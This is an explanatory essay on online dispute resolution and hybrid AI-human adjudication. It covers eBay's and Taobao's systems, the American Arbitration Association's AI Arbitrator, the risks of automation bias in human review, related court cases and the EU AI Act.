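# Lessons from online dispute resolution for hybrid AI and human adjudication

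## What is online dispute resolution, and how does AI enter it?

Online dispute resolution (ODR) is the settling of disputes mainly through software and remote communication, by negotiation, mediation or a decision. It began in the mid-1990s, when people started buying from strangers on the internet and found that going to court over small losses wasn't worth the trouble. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, trace its spread from online marketplaces to courts and tribunals, which now use it for small claims, traffic cases, evictions and family matters. Some institutions have since added AI systems that draft decisions for people to review. An adjudicator is whoever decides a dispute, whether a judge, an arbitrator, a jury, a platform employee or an AI system. A hybrid adjudicator is a system in which AI produces or proposes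 a decision and people review, change or replace it.

Definitions of ODR vary in scope. Wolters Kluwer's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* recounts that UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, chose a definition broad enough to include ombudsmen and complaints boards. The Civil Justice Council's *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015), a report on the courts of England and Wales, uses a narrower definition that excludes video hearings because they only move the existing court procedure onto a screen.

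### Three ways to settle a 60-dollar complaint

A buyer pays 60 dollars for headphones listed as new, but they arrive with worn ear pads and the buyer wants a refund. The seller answers that the photographs showed the wear. If the two agree by message that the buyer keeps the headphones and gets 20 dollars back, they have negotiated. In mediation, a third person asks each side what would satisfy them and suggests the 20 dollars, which either side can refuse. In adjudication, the third person looks at the listing and the photographs and orders or denies a refund, whether or not the parties agree. Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, calls adjudication "evaluation" and places it last, for cases that the parties could not settle themselves.

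Software can play a part in all three. Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, who wrote the first book on ODR, called technology the "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the human neutral. In a negotiation, software might only carry messages and track deadlines. In an adjudication, it may sort the evidence for a person or produce the decision itself.

### The eBay and PayPal system

Katsh ran a pilot for eBay, the auction and shopping site, in 1999. A mediation company, SquareTrade, then handled several million cases before eBay brought the work in house. Colin Rule directed ODR at eBay and its payment company PayPal from 2003 to 2011, and his account is the main source for how their system worked. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, Rule (2017) reports that only about 1 percent of purchases led to a problem, but at eBay's volume that meant more disputes than a thousand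 skilled mediators could have handled. The average sum at stake was about 100 dollars. Because users would not pay 50 dollars to recover 50, eBay bore the cost itself and justified it by the extra business that buyers brought once they trusted the site.

The process was a series of steps, and either party could move the case to the next one without the other's agreement. In the first step, the buyer of the headphones fills in a form that asks whether the item never arrived or differed from the listing, for example because it was broken, counterfeit or the wrong colour. The software composes the buyer's opening message from the answers. Buyers don't write this message themselves because Rule's team had noticed that the first message set the tone for the rest of the thread, and that threads that began angrily seldom recovered. The seller writes the first free-text message because sellers have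 more to lose from a bad review and so more reason to be polite.

Next, buyer and seller negotiate through eBay's own messaging. Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel (2014), in *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process*, give the timetable: the buyer had 30 days from the delivery date to contact the seller, and could escalate the case if three business days of contact had not solved it. (The Civil Justice Council gave the waiting period as eight days a year later; eBay adjusted its rules often.)

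If the buyer escalates, an eBay employee reads the file and decides, normally within 48 hours, whether to refund the full price and original shipping, which is the most a buyer can get. If the headphones' battery had caught fire and burned the desk under it, eBay would have refunded the 60 dollars, but the buyer would have had to go to court to seek compensation for the desk. Because of this cap, the employee only has to decide whether the headphones matched their listing.

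The payment company can enforce a decision without a court because it already controls the money. Under PayPal's *What are holds, limitations and reserves?*, PayPal may freeze the disputed amount in the seller's account, then release it if the seller wins or take it if the buyer does. PayPal wording collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Temporary Holds for Disputed Transactions Clause in Contracts* extends the same hold to claims filed with eBay, provided the seller has authorised eBay to draw on the account. In its own buyer-protection programme in the United States, PayPal reserves the right to decide "in its sole discretion" which claims qualify. A claimant who wins in an ordinary small-claims court may still have to collect the money, whereas a party who loses on eBay has to start again elsewhere.

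### How much of it ran without staff

The usual figure for the scale of this system, 60 million disputes a year, comes from eBay itself. Rule put it on a slide in November 2010, while still an eBay director, next to the claim that software alone resolved 90 percent of them. The Civil Justice Council repeated the 60 million in February 2015 without giving a source. When Rule used the figure again in 2017, he cited a February 2015 BBC News story about "eBay-style online courts", which was very probably about the Council's report. Rule may therefore have cited a story that was repeating eBay's own figure, and none of these accounts relies on a count made outside eBay.

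Rule gave both figures again in an interview for ABA Journal's *How AI has supercharged dispute resolution and arbitration* (2026). By then Rule had founded Modria, a company built on eBay's technology, and gone on to run ODR.com, a for-profit subsidiary of the American Arbitration Association that sells dispute resolution systems to courts. The figures may well be right, but they come from someone with a stake in them.

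The 90 percent figure also covers less than it seems to. A large share of eBay's cases involved winning bidders who never paid, not faulty goods. The seller reported the bidder, the software offered the bidder a few set replies, and the seller could close the case by giving the bidder a "strike". Bidders who received several strikes lost their accounts. Del Duca and colleagues put these cases at tens of millions a year, with no employee involved unless a bidder appealed. Even then, the software automatically granted every first appeal, though bidders didn't know this, and by Rule's count 98 percent of appeals were first appeals. Many other disputes ended because the buyer and seller reached an agreement themselves.

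In the headphones case, two people disagree about the condition of an object. Disputes like this went to employees, who handled a tenth of the 60 million cases a year, or six million. The software handled the other 90 percent without weighing evidence. It used what Rule describes as "a complicated set of if then rules" to send each case down the right channel. The 90 percent figure therefore offers little encouragement to a court that hopes to automate contested cases.

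### The people who decide

Employees decide disputes cheaply and quickly, but they work for the platform, which earns fees from sellers and needs buyers to come back. Other systems let users decide instead. The Civil Justice Council describes how Marktplaats, eBay's Dutch subsidiary, put disputes over reviews before a volunteer jury. Twenty-one experienced users, drawn at random, had ten days to read the arguments, and the majority decided whether the review stayed up. The Chinese marketplace Taobao ran volunteer juries on a much larger scale. Panels like these, drawn from ordinary users, are called crowd juries, whether the jurors are volunteers or paid.

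Kleros and UMA, two projects built on blockchains, pay anonymous strangers to act as jurors. The jurors stake tokens, or deposit cryptocurrency, and can lose some of it if they vote against the majority.

Professional arbitrators, who predate online dispute resolution, are private decision-makers whose authority comes from a contract between the parties. Their binding decision is called an award. The American Arbitration Association, the most prominent arbitration organization in the United States, now offers an AI arbitrator that drafts awards. eBay sent disputes over reviews of car sales to outside neutrals, for $130 per filing, and gave them four written grounds for removing a review from a seller's score.

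Public tribunals have moved online too. Canada has the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and the Civil Justice Council's group wanted judges in England and Wales to decide claims below 25,000 pounds largely from electronic documents. Judges have a salary and a public duty, whereas jurors who stake tokens risk losing their deposit. These incentives influence their decisions, and so influence any model trained on them.

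### From past decisions to a trained model

Engineers at eBay wrote their if-then rules by hand and could read them back. A language model, by contrast, is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on an enormous general collection of writing. They then fine-tune it for disputes by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for that purpose.

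Suppose a marketplace has 50,000 closed files, each containing the evidence (the listing, photographs and messages) and an employee's written decision. The training program feeds in the evidence, compares the model's predictions with the decision word by word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the employee's words more probable. After enough repetitions, the model will respond to a new file about worn headphones with a decision much like the ones employees used to write. It learns this pattern without anyone defining "as described" for it, and the pattern includes habits that nobody would have written into a rule. If employees tended to turn down buyers who wrote in broken English, the model can learn to do that too.

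Past decisions give one answer per case. Training on human feedback adds judgments about the model's own work. The model writes two drafts for the headphones case, one that refunds all 60 dollars and one that refunds 20, and a reviewer marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score drafts as the reviewers would. The developer then trains the first model further to write drafts that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the first model directly from the choices. The simplest method is to add the reviewer's corrected draft to the training examples and fine-tune the model again.

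Panel feedback is any response by human decision-makers that a developer uses to train or adjust an AI adjudicator, such as a vote, edit, rating or reversal. Some of these convey much more information than others. A reversal without an explanation shows that the reviewer thought the result was wrong, but not whether the model misinterpreted the photographs or the policy. An edit shows what the reviewer would have written instead. A jury vote of 11 to 10 shows that the case was close, but a system that stores only the winner will train on it exactly as it would on a vote of 21 to 0.

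These pieces form a loop. The AI drafts a decision in each case, people correct the draft or let it stand, and the corrections train the next version of the AI, which drafts later decisions. In principle, each dispute makes the adjudicator a little better at deciding the next one.

eBay had a loop of its own, with people doing the learning. Rule's staff noticed a stream of quarrels over who should pay for return shipping, and persuaded the team in charge of the selling form to make sellers state their return terms in the listing. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30 percent in the next quarter, Rule reports. Everyone involved could name the change and the reason for it. Training on corrections spreads a change over billions of parameters, and afterwards no one can point to the line that moved.

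The feedback loop can also perpetuate mistakes. A reviewer may leave a draft unedited because they checked it and agreed, or because they were too rushed to check it properly, and the training data will look the same in both cases. If the draft was wrong, the next version of the model is more likely to repeat the error. Disputes that the parties settle or abandon before review produce no corrections, so the model is trained on corrections from the remaining disputes, which will not be a representative sample of those filed.

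### The missing right answer

Developers can judge a new version of a chess program by whether it wins more games, and new code by whether it passes a set of tests. A few disputes are nearly as clear, since a carrier's tracking record will usually settle whether a parcel arrived. But in the headphones dispute, no independent record shows whether ear pads in that state still count as new, or whether the wear is worth 20 dollars or 60. The only available answer is what a person or a panel decided after looking at the file. The developer therefore scores the model by how often it agrees with the panel, whose decisions both settle disputes and set the standard for measuring the model.

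Suppose, for illustration, that every case has a right answer, refund or no refund, and that the panel finds it in 90 of 100 cases. A model that matched the panel every time, mistakes included, would score higher on agreement than a model that was always right, which would agree with the panel in only 90 cases. A model that agreed in 95 cases could be right in as few as 85, if all five disagreements were on cases the panel got right, or as many as 95, if all five were on the panel's errors. The developer would see the same score either way. The panel's accuracy is also an assumption here, and nobody can check it without the independent record that is missing.

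eBay met this problem long before anyone proposed an AI adjudicator. The obvious substitute for correctness was to ask users whether they were satisfied, and it failed. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, found that satisfaction mostly followed the result: winners were pleased and losers were not. The company could also raise the scores whenever it liked by paying out more claims.

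Rule's team instead measured behaviour, calculating what several hundred thousand buyers each spent in the three months after a given month as a percentage of what they had spent in the three months before it. The figure was about 108 percent for buyers who filed no dispute in that month, 114 for those who filed one, and 117 for those who reached a friendly settlement. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending by more than those who filed none. Only buyers whose cases took more than six weeks had a lower figure than the non-filers. Rule concludes that a quick, visible process builds trust whatever its outcome.

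That may be so, although buyers chose whether to file, and those who did may already have meant to stay. The ratio has a worse defect as a measure of decisions. If a buyer whom eBay rightly refused and a buyer whom it wrongly refused both keep shopping, both count as successes. The ratio also leaves out sellers, including the seller of the headphones, who may have described them accurately. A platform that trained an AI adjudicator to raise the ratio would get fast decisions that suit buyers.

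## How do current hybrid adjudicators work?

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes it as the first from a major arbitral institution. Its rival JAMS offered AI transcription of hearings but no AI decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Kleros has tested AI models as jurors, but on a very different kind of case.

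The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone, according to the launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Frank Rossi, the association's chief operating officer, explained on its podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* that it started there because it handles thousands of construction cases a year, hundreds of them without a hearing, and so already had the briefs and awards to build from. Bridget McCormack, who led the association at the launch, said on the same podcast that "AI Arbitrator" is shorthand for a series of agents, meaning programs built on language models that each do one part of the job.

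### From filing to signed award

Suppose a drywall firm says a general contractor owes it $40,000 for extra work. The contractor replies that nobody signed a change order, the written approval their contract requires for extras. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set out the current procedure.

The firm files online, attaches the contract and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has 10 business days to agree to the process. If the contractor refuses, the association refunds the money and, where the contract already calls for the association's services, moves the case to ordinary arbitration. If the contractor agrees, both sides have consented to let the AI make a "preliminary decision" that a human arbitrator will review and finalize.

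Each side then submits its argument and evidence. The firm has 10 business days, the contractor has the next 10, and the firm gets another 10 to reply. The AI and the arbitrator may consider only these submissions, and there is no hearing where someone could ask the site manager what was agreed.

The software breaks each submission down into claims, the elements of each claim (the points that a party must prove), the evidence for each element and the legal authority. It then asks the party to confirm this breakdown. The drywall firm might notice that the breakdown leaves out a text message in which the site manager told it to go ahead, and add the message. Next, the software summarizes the whole case with a timeline. Both parties can comment on this summary, and the arbitrator sees their comments.

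McCormack regards this exchange as the system's main advantage over a court. She cites research on procedural justice showing that people accept a loss more readily when they believe the decision-maker understood them, and she argues that judges have too many cases to check their understanding with each party. She may be right, but a party that feels understood can still lose a case it should have won.

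The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and if a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that person and the AI picks another. The rules contain no criteria for the choice. This matters because the system that writes the draft also selects the person who checks it. If the selection favoured arbitrators who finish quickly, it would probably also favour those who change little in the draft. Nothing suggests this has happened, but published criteria would let outsiders rule it out.

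The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page gives the most detailed account of what the arbitrator does next. The AI lists the key issues in the case, and the arbitrator edits the list. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. Finally, the AI drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator can approve it, edit it or rewrite any part before signing. Dechert, a law firm that follows the system, also says the arbitrator directs the analysis before revising the draft.

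The early steps may matter more than the last one. Suppose the AI frames the main issue in the drywall case as whether the contractor signed a change order. The contractor didn't, so the firm loses. But the firm could win if the arbitrator, before the AI drafts the award, adds the issue of whether the site manager's text message waived the need for a signature. An arbitrator who skims the list of issues and waits for the draft will get a well-organized award that doesn't address the waiver.

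The parties confirm the summaries, but they don't see the issue analysis or the draft award before they receive the signed award. They then have 10 business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The firm can therefore have the total corrected if the AI adds up the invoices wrongly, but if the AI misreads the change-order clause, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final.

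The American Arbitration Association has already tightened the wording of this process once. Under its original *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the AI prepared its draft after the submission period ended, and the arbitrator was responsible for "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" it. The amended rules place the draft after the parties' comments and add "revising as needed" to the arbitrator's duties. Some tension remains between the documents, because parties who opt in agree to a preliminary decision by the AI, while the association states on its public page that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". That statement is accurate only if the arbitrator really decides the case instead of just signing the AI's draft.

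### How the association trained it

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's account that draws on an interview with the official in charge, reports that the developers used more than 1,500 of the association's construction awards, then fine-tuned the system on expert-labelled examples. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback over repeated rounds of testing. Rossi adds that arbitrators wrote down how they review and reason about a case, and that the developers built this into the system.

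"Trained" may cover more than one technique here. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) mentions "legal prompts", and the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes carefully engineered prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a fixed collection of documents for relevant passages and passes them to the language model with the question. Mistakes are easier to correct with retrieval than with fine-tuning. Staff can delete a bad award from the collection so that the model stops receiving it, but the award's influence on a fine-tuned model is harder to remove. The association hasn't explained in these documents how much of the system's behaviour comes from each technique.

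In *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), slides for a February 2026 meeting, the American Arbitration Association's technology chief, Diana Didia, described how the association measures its system's accuracy. The association tested the system on completed cases before launch. Its benchmark is "human parity", meaning performance as good as a person's, since perfection isn't available. This is a sensible standard for a product, but there is no independent right answer to check against, so matching an old award shows that the system is accurate only if the award was correct.

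The slides also list "ongoing review through human edits" among the accuracy measures, so the association looks at what arbitrators change. The slides, the rules and the association's question-and-answer pages don't make clear whether it also uses those changes to train the AI. Staff might only count the edits, or they might read them and rewrite a prompt. They might also turn the edited drafts into training examples, which would make the AI Arbitrator the kind of learning system that worries critics and attracts developers. The association promises in its rules that case material will stay confidential and that AI access to it is "limited and secure". All of these uses are compatible with that promise, so a drywall firm that opts in can't tell from the rules whether its award will help to decide someone else's case.

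### Savings and caseload

The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI Arbitrator resolves cases 20 to 25 percent faster and at 35 percent or more below the usual cost. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025, attributes these figures to "early testing", three weeks before the service launched. The association's current page gives the same range for time but calls it "early results from the AI Arbitrator", which readers could easily take to mean results from live cases. Neither page gives the number of test cases or states the basis for comparison.

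The association has also projected that a small documents-only case, which normally takes 60 to 75 days, will take 30 to 45 with the AI Arbitrator. That implies a cut of 40 to 50 percent, which doesn't fit the first claim of 20 to 25 percent. It doesn't fit the rules very well either. If both sides use all the time allowed, the contractor's answer, the three submissions and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, before counting the period for comments on the summaries. The projection can hold only if parties file well ahead of their deadlines or if the association starts counting after the filing date. In either case, much of the time is spent waiting for the parties, which no improvement in the AI will shorten.

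Few parties had tried it by the spring of 2026. In The Verge's early February interview, *The surprising case for AI judges*, the host said the system had one case, while the organization administers more than half a million disputes a year. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), another law firm's review, reports that the system had not issued an award as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Rossi had expected slow uptake, and said on the podcast that perhaps nobody wanted to be first. The association's current page does not give the number of cases decided.

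The American Arbitration Association has extended its AI Arbitrator from construction to commercial cases without publishing any record of how it had performed in construction cases. *AI Arbitration Explained*, dated 17 July 2026, described a service for construction cases only. The association's current page also covers commercial cases, so the expansion came later in the year. The rules set no fixed limit on the size of a claim, although the July article advises against using the system for large-dollar claims, complex cases or anything that needs witnesses.

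It has also released a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which runs one party's submission through the same analysis and returns a non-binding predicted outcome. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers present it as a way to ease sceptics into using the main product. Before the other side has filed anything, a party that can afford several attempts can also use it to revise its argument and see whether the prediction improves.

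### How much does the arbitrator really check?

Everything the association promises about fairness depends on the arbitrator's review. According to its question-and-answer page, the arbitrator is responsible for noticing and fixing the AI's mistakes. The association gives arbitrators special training for this but little time, since the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the $2,500 fee has to pay for both the arbitrator and the association. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, the whole fee would pay for a little over six hours of an arbitrator's work, before the association takes its share.

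The need to save money also discourages independent review. An arbitrator who reads every document and forms a view before comparing it with the draft has done nearly all the work of an ordinary case, so most of the savings have to come from work the arbitrator no longer does. Rossi acknowledged this on the podcast: "We do want to reduce the human touch points, as much as possible". The association does keep support staff on hand for parties who get stuck. The work arbitrators no longer do includes drudgery, like summarizing invoices, but also the slow reading in which a careful arbitrator would have noticed that the site manager's text message came two days after the work was finished.

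Psychologists distinguish two ways in which a draft can mislead its reviewer. In anchoring, the first figure a person sees pulls their later estimates toward it. Suppose an arbitrator would have awarded the drywall firm $20,000 without seeing a draft. Given a draft award of $31,000, they work through the invoices, decide that the draft is too generous and cut it to $27,000. They have checked everything, but their award is still $7,000 higher than it would have been without the draft. In over-reliance, also called automation bias, the reviewer doesn't check at all. The arbitrator doesn't open the contract because they assume that a system trained on 1,500 awards has read it correctly.

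Over-reliance and anchoring have different remedies. Making arbitrators slow down and verify each citation would reduce over-reliance but might do little about anchoring, because an anchored arbitrator is already working hard. Asking arbitrators to write down a provisional result before they see the draft would help with anchoring. In the association's process, the arbitrator sees the AI's summary first, then its list of issues, then its analysis, and finally the draft. By then the arbitrator has helped shape the analysis, which is good for engagement, but has had no obvious chance to form a view without the AI's framing.

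Records of past cases don't show how large either effect is. Suppose arbitrators reverse 5 drafts in every 100. The AI may have got 5 wrong and the arbitrators caught them all. Or it may have got 20 wrong and the arbitrators caught a quarter of them, so 15 bad awards went out with a human signature. The association would see the same reversal rate in both cases, and could reasonably take it as a good sign.

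A controlled experiment could separate these cases. Researchers would give arbitrators the same case file and randomly choose which of them also received an AI draft. Some drafts would contain planted errors, such as an invented precedent or a misread clause, and the researchers would count how many errors the arbitrators caught and how many sound passages they made worse. To measure anchoring, the researchers would randomly vary the sum in the draft and compare the average awards. If arbitrators who saw drafts with the higher sum awarded more on average, the researchers could attribute the difference to the draft, even if nobody knew the correct sum.

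The association's rules, slides and explanatory pages include no result of this kind, so its assurance that an experienced arbitrator validates every output describes only what is supposed to happen. McCormack said on the podcast that the association had let an outside academic, John Choi of Washington University in St. Louis, test its systems and that a white paper would follow. Such a test would be welcome, but evaluating the AI alone would not measure the combined accuracy of the arbitrator and the AI, which is what matters to the parties.

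A survey that the association ran with the legal research company Jus Mundi doesn't fill the gap. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who don't. The title attributes this trust to experience, but it could just as well be that people who already trust AI choose to use it. Even if experience does build trust, that isn't clearly good for a system whose safety depends on sceptical reviewers. An arbitrator who has approved forty sound drafts in a row has good reason to trust the forty-first, and so is less likely to find a mistake in it.

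McCormack's reply to such worries is that people are unreliable too. In the interview with The Verge, she pointed to the high rate at which appeal courts reverse trial judges and to estimates that 3 to 5 percent of criminal convictions are wrong. Those figures are weak evidence about documents-only construction cases, but her general point is fair. To be worth having, a hybrid adjudicator only has to do better than an arbitrator working alone at a price the parties can afford, and for many small firms the realistic alternative is to give up on the claim. But we have no measurement of either side of that comparison.

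### What courts have done about heavy reliance on AI

In two court cases, the losing party suspected that AI had written the award and complained that the human arbitrator had used it without the parties' agreement. Neither case involved the association's AI Arbitrator.

On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a dispute between an association of residential care providers and the province's health agency. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning. The sole arbitrator had used an AI tool, and every legal citation in the award was made up. The court held that an arbitrator who hands the core of the decision to AI commits a serious procedural failing. It did not ban the use of AI,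 which in Mayer Brown's summary may assist with the decision but must not drive it.

This line is hard to apply because delegation can leave no trace in the award. The arbitrator in Quebec left clear evidence, since anyone who looked up the citations would find that the cases didn't exist. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could tell if there were no hallucinations. An arbitrator who signs a competent AI draft without reading the file has delegated just as much, but the award will look normal. As models invent fewer citations, this evidence will become rarer, while the delegation may become more common.

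The American case shows how weak the remaining evidence can be. John LaPaglia lost a consumer claim against Valve, which runs the Steam video game store, before an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate the award, partly because the arbitrator had combined the claim with those of 22 other people without consent and had allegedly used ChatGPT to write the decision. According to the petition, the ten-day hearing produced a 2,000-page transcript, and the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over the Christmas holidays and just before a planned trip to the Galapagos. LaPaglia also alleged that the award contained facts that were untrue or absent from the record.

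LaPaglia's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the award, and it said an AI probably had. The law blog post The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) calls the claim "iffy" partly because it relied on this answer. A chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is poor evidence. The facts from outside the record are more troubling, although human arbitrators also sometimes bring in facts they only partly remember.

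In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition in *LaPaglia v. Valve* for lack of jurisdiction, because the case raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 that federal courts require for a suit between citizens of different states. The judge did not consider the allegations about AI (LexisNexis, *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award*, 2026), so the case does not settle whether an American arbitrator may let AI write an award. But it shows that a party with a small claim, the kind that hybrid adjudicators are built for, may have trouble getting a federal court to consider the matter.

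A court with jurisdiction might not help much either. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, judges can overturn an award only on a few narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and they generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a hallucinated citation alone probably wouldn't be enough. If so, an award like the one in Quebec might survive in the United States. Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University thinks it would be more doubtful whether an award would survive if no human had signed off on it. Courts could face that question, since Rossi expects that some parties may eventually agree to accept the AI's decision without a human arbitrator.

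Both parties to an AI Arbitrator case have agreed to the use of AI, so neither can easily challenge the award later because the arbitrator used it. They can still complain that the human review never really took place, but the American Arbitration Association's rules give them little access to evidence. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any of the association's staff to testify in court. They can request case documents, but only those that the association doesn't consider privileged or confidential, and they have never seen the AI's draft. A contractor who suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it would need to know what the arbitrator changed, or how long the file was open, and has no right to either. *AI arbitrators*, a comment on the launch by the British law firm Travers Smith, anticipated that parties would want to know in each case whether the human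 had confirmed or overturned the AI. Publishing the draft with the final award would show them this at almost no cost, although it would also give the losing side arguments against the award.

AI-drafted awards may also be harder to enforce abroad. Most countries enforce foreign awards under the New York Convention, and Akin Gump's lawyers warn that a losing party might argue that an AI-drafted award was not "made by arbitrators", as the treaty requires, or that it offends the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect. A human signature reduces the first risk but may not remove it. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the state Assembly. Horton expects that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration would conflict with the federal Act, which limits states' power to interfere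 with arbitration.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act regulates the system itself before a dispute arises. It classes AI as "high-risk" if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete case, or if it is used similarly in alternative dispute resolution (arbitration, mediation and other substitutes for a court). A tool that drafts awards fits this description closely. The Act would not normally cover an American construction dispute, but it might if the parties intend to use the award in Europe. Akin Gump's lawyers advise parties to check before they opt in.

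Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organization that develops the system. It must manage risks, control the quality of training and testing data, and meet standards of accuracy, transparency and cybersecurity. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must carry out the human oversight that the provider specifies, monitor the system's performance, keep logs and report serious incidents. An arbitral institution that built and ran its own AI would probably have both sets of duties. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this category of system, so parties should check the current text to see whether the duties apply yet.

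Two provisions are directly relevant to hybrid adjudication. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias and can disregard or override an output. This allows the arbitrator to check the AI's output, but the law can't ensure that the arbitrator does so attentively. Article 15 covers systems that continue learning after release, and requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones. An institution that trained its AI on lightly edited versions of the AI's own drafts would have to show how it had dealt with that risk.

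## How well do volunteer juries decide?

eBay India launched its Community Court in 2008 for sellers who objected to bad reviews. The seller appealed, 21 randomly chosen users read both sides, and if 11 of them found the review unjustified, eBay removed it. ChannelX's *eBay India launch Community Court for feedback*, a trade news report on the launch, noted that there was no further appeal.

Dimov (2017) describes the procedure in *Crowdsourced online dispute resolution*. The seller could write up to 5,000 characters and attach three photographs. The buyer had ten days to answer in kind, and the seller then had two days for a last reply. The software gave each juror a random case at login, excluding any that involved a buyer or seller the juror had traded with or judged before. Voting stopped once either side had 11 votes. The procedure was free and took at most 22 days. eBay has since closed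 the court. Dimov says its Dutch successor on Marktplaats used 11 jurors, but the Civil Justice Council reported 21.

The number of votes needed to win matters as much as the number of jurors. In *Community Court Changes*, a thread on eBay India's forum, one user complained that sellers would now need 71 percent of the votes, or 15 on a panel of 21. This is weak evidence, but if the user was right, eBay had shifted the benefit of the doubt to buyers. A seller with 13 votes would have won under the old rule and lost under the new one, so an AI trained only on the results would learn opposite outcomes from the same vote.

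### Taobao's Public Jury

eBay's jurors decided only whether a review stayed up. Taobao's jurors decided who got the money, and they cast enough votes for researchers to study. Alibaba, Taobao's owner, opened the Public Jury in 2012, and by the end of 2018 about 1.7 million users had cast more than 100 million votes in 16 million cases. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, obtained the votes for one type of case from June 2016 to February 2018: disputes in which a dissatisfied buyer typically wanted a refund and the seller refused. Their data cover 618,329 cases, 155,520 jurors and 6.2 million votes. They call their study the first empirical investigation of crowd-judging.

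Volunteers needed a Taobao account more than a year old and a good credit record. They also had to complete training and pass exams before they could judge a given category of case. To stop parties from packing the jury with friends, Taobao waited until enough cases of one type had accumulated, shuffled them into packs, sent each pack to a random subset of jurors, and shuffled the order again for each juror. Jurors saw the evidence without the parties' names or addresses and voted alone. They learned the tally only when they logged in again after the case was over.

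The first side to reach a set number of votes won. The number was 16 at first, so a case took between 16 and 31 votes. Taobao lowered it to 7 in August 2016, so a case took between 7 and 13 votes, and raised it back to 16 in January 2018. If the buyer won, Taobao could take the refund from the frozen payment or from the seller's deposit. Jurors earned 10 experience points for each vote whichever side won, so unlike jurors on some paid systems, they gained nothing by guessing how the majority would vote.

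In *You Be the Judge*, an excerpt from a book on Chinese e-commerce, Liu adds that points earned jurors virtual titles or a donation to charity by Taobao. Jurors could also write comments, which could show Taobao which policies to change when votes alone couldn't. In 2013 alone, jurors' feedback led Taobao to adjust more than 140 policies.

The jury reached a result within 73 minutes in half the cases, whereas Taobao's staff normally took three to four days. The study's main text gives 73 minutes as the median under the 7-vote rule, but its appendix shows that this is the median for the whole period. The median was 40 minutes under the 7-vote rule and 22 hours under the 16-vote rule. Most of those 22 hours passed before anyone voted, because Taobao released cases in batches. The voting itself took a median of 31 minutes under the 7-vote rule and just under three hours under the 16-vote rule.

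### Comparing jurors within the same case

Sellers complained that a jury made up mostly of buyers wouldn't treat them fairly. About 80 percent of the jurors were buyers, and buyers cast 85 percent of the votes. Sellers won about 38 percent of cases, but that doesn't prove the juries were unfair, since the sellers who lost may have deserved to lose.

Kwan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing jurors who had voted on the same case. Suppose 12 jurors look at photographs of a scratched kettle. Ten of the jurors are buyers, who split five to five, and two are sellers, who both vote for the seller in the dispute. All 12 saw the same photographs, so the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference between the groups. In a single case the difference could easily be chance, but over hundreds of thousands of cases chance differences largely cancel out. Their regression gives each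 case its own baseline, so a case that nearly every juror decides for the buyer doesn't distort the result. It also adjusts for each juror's age, gender, province and experience.

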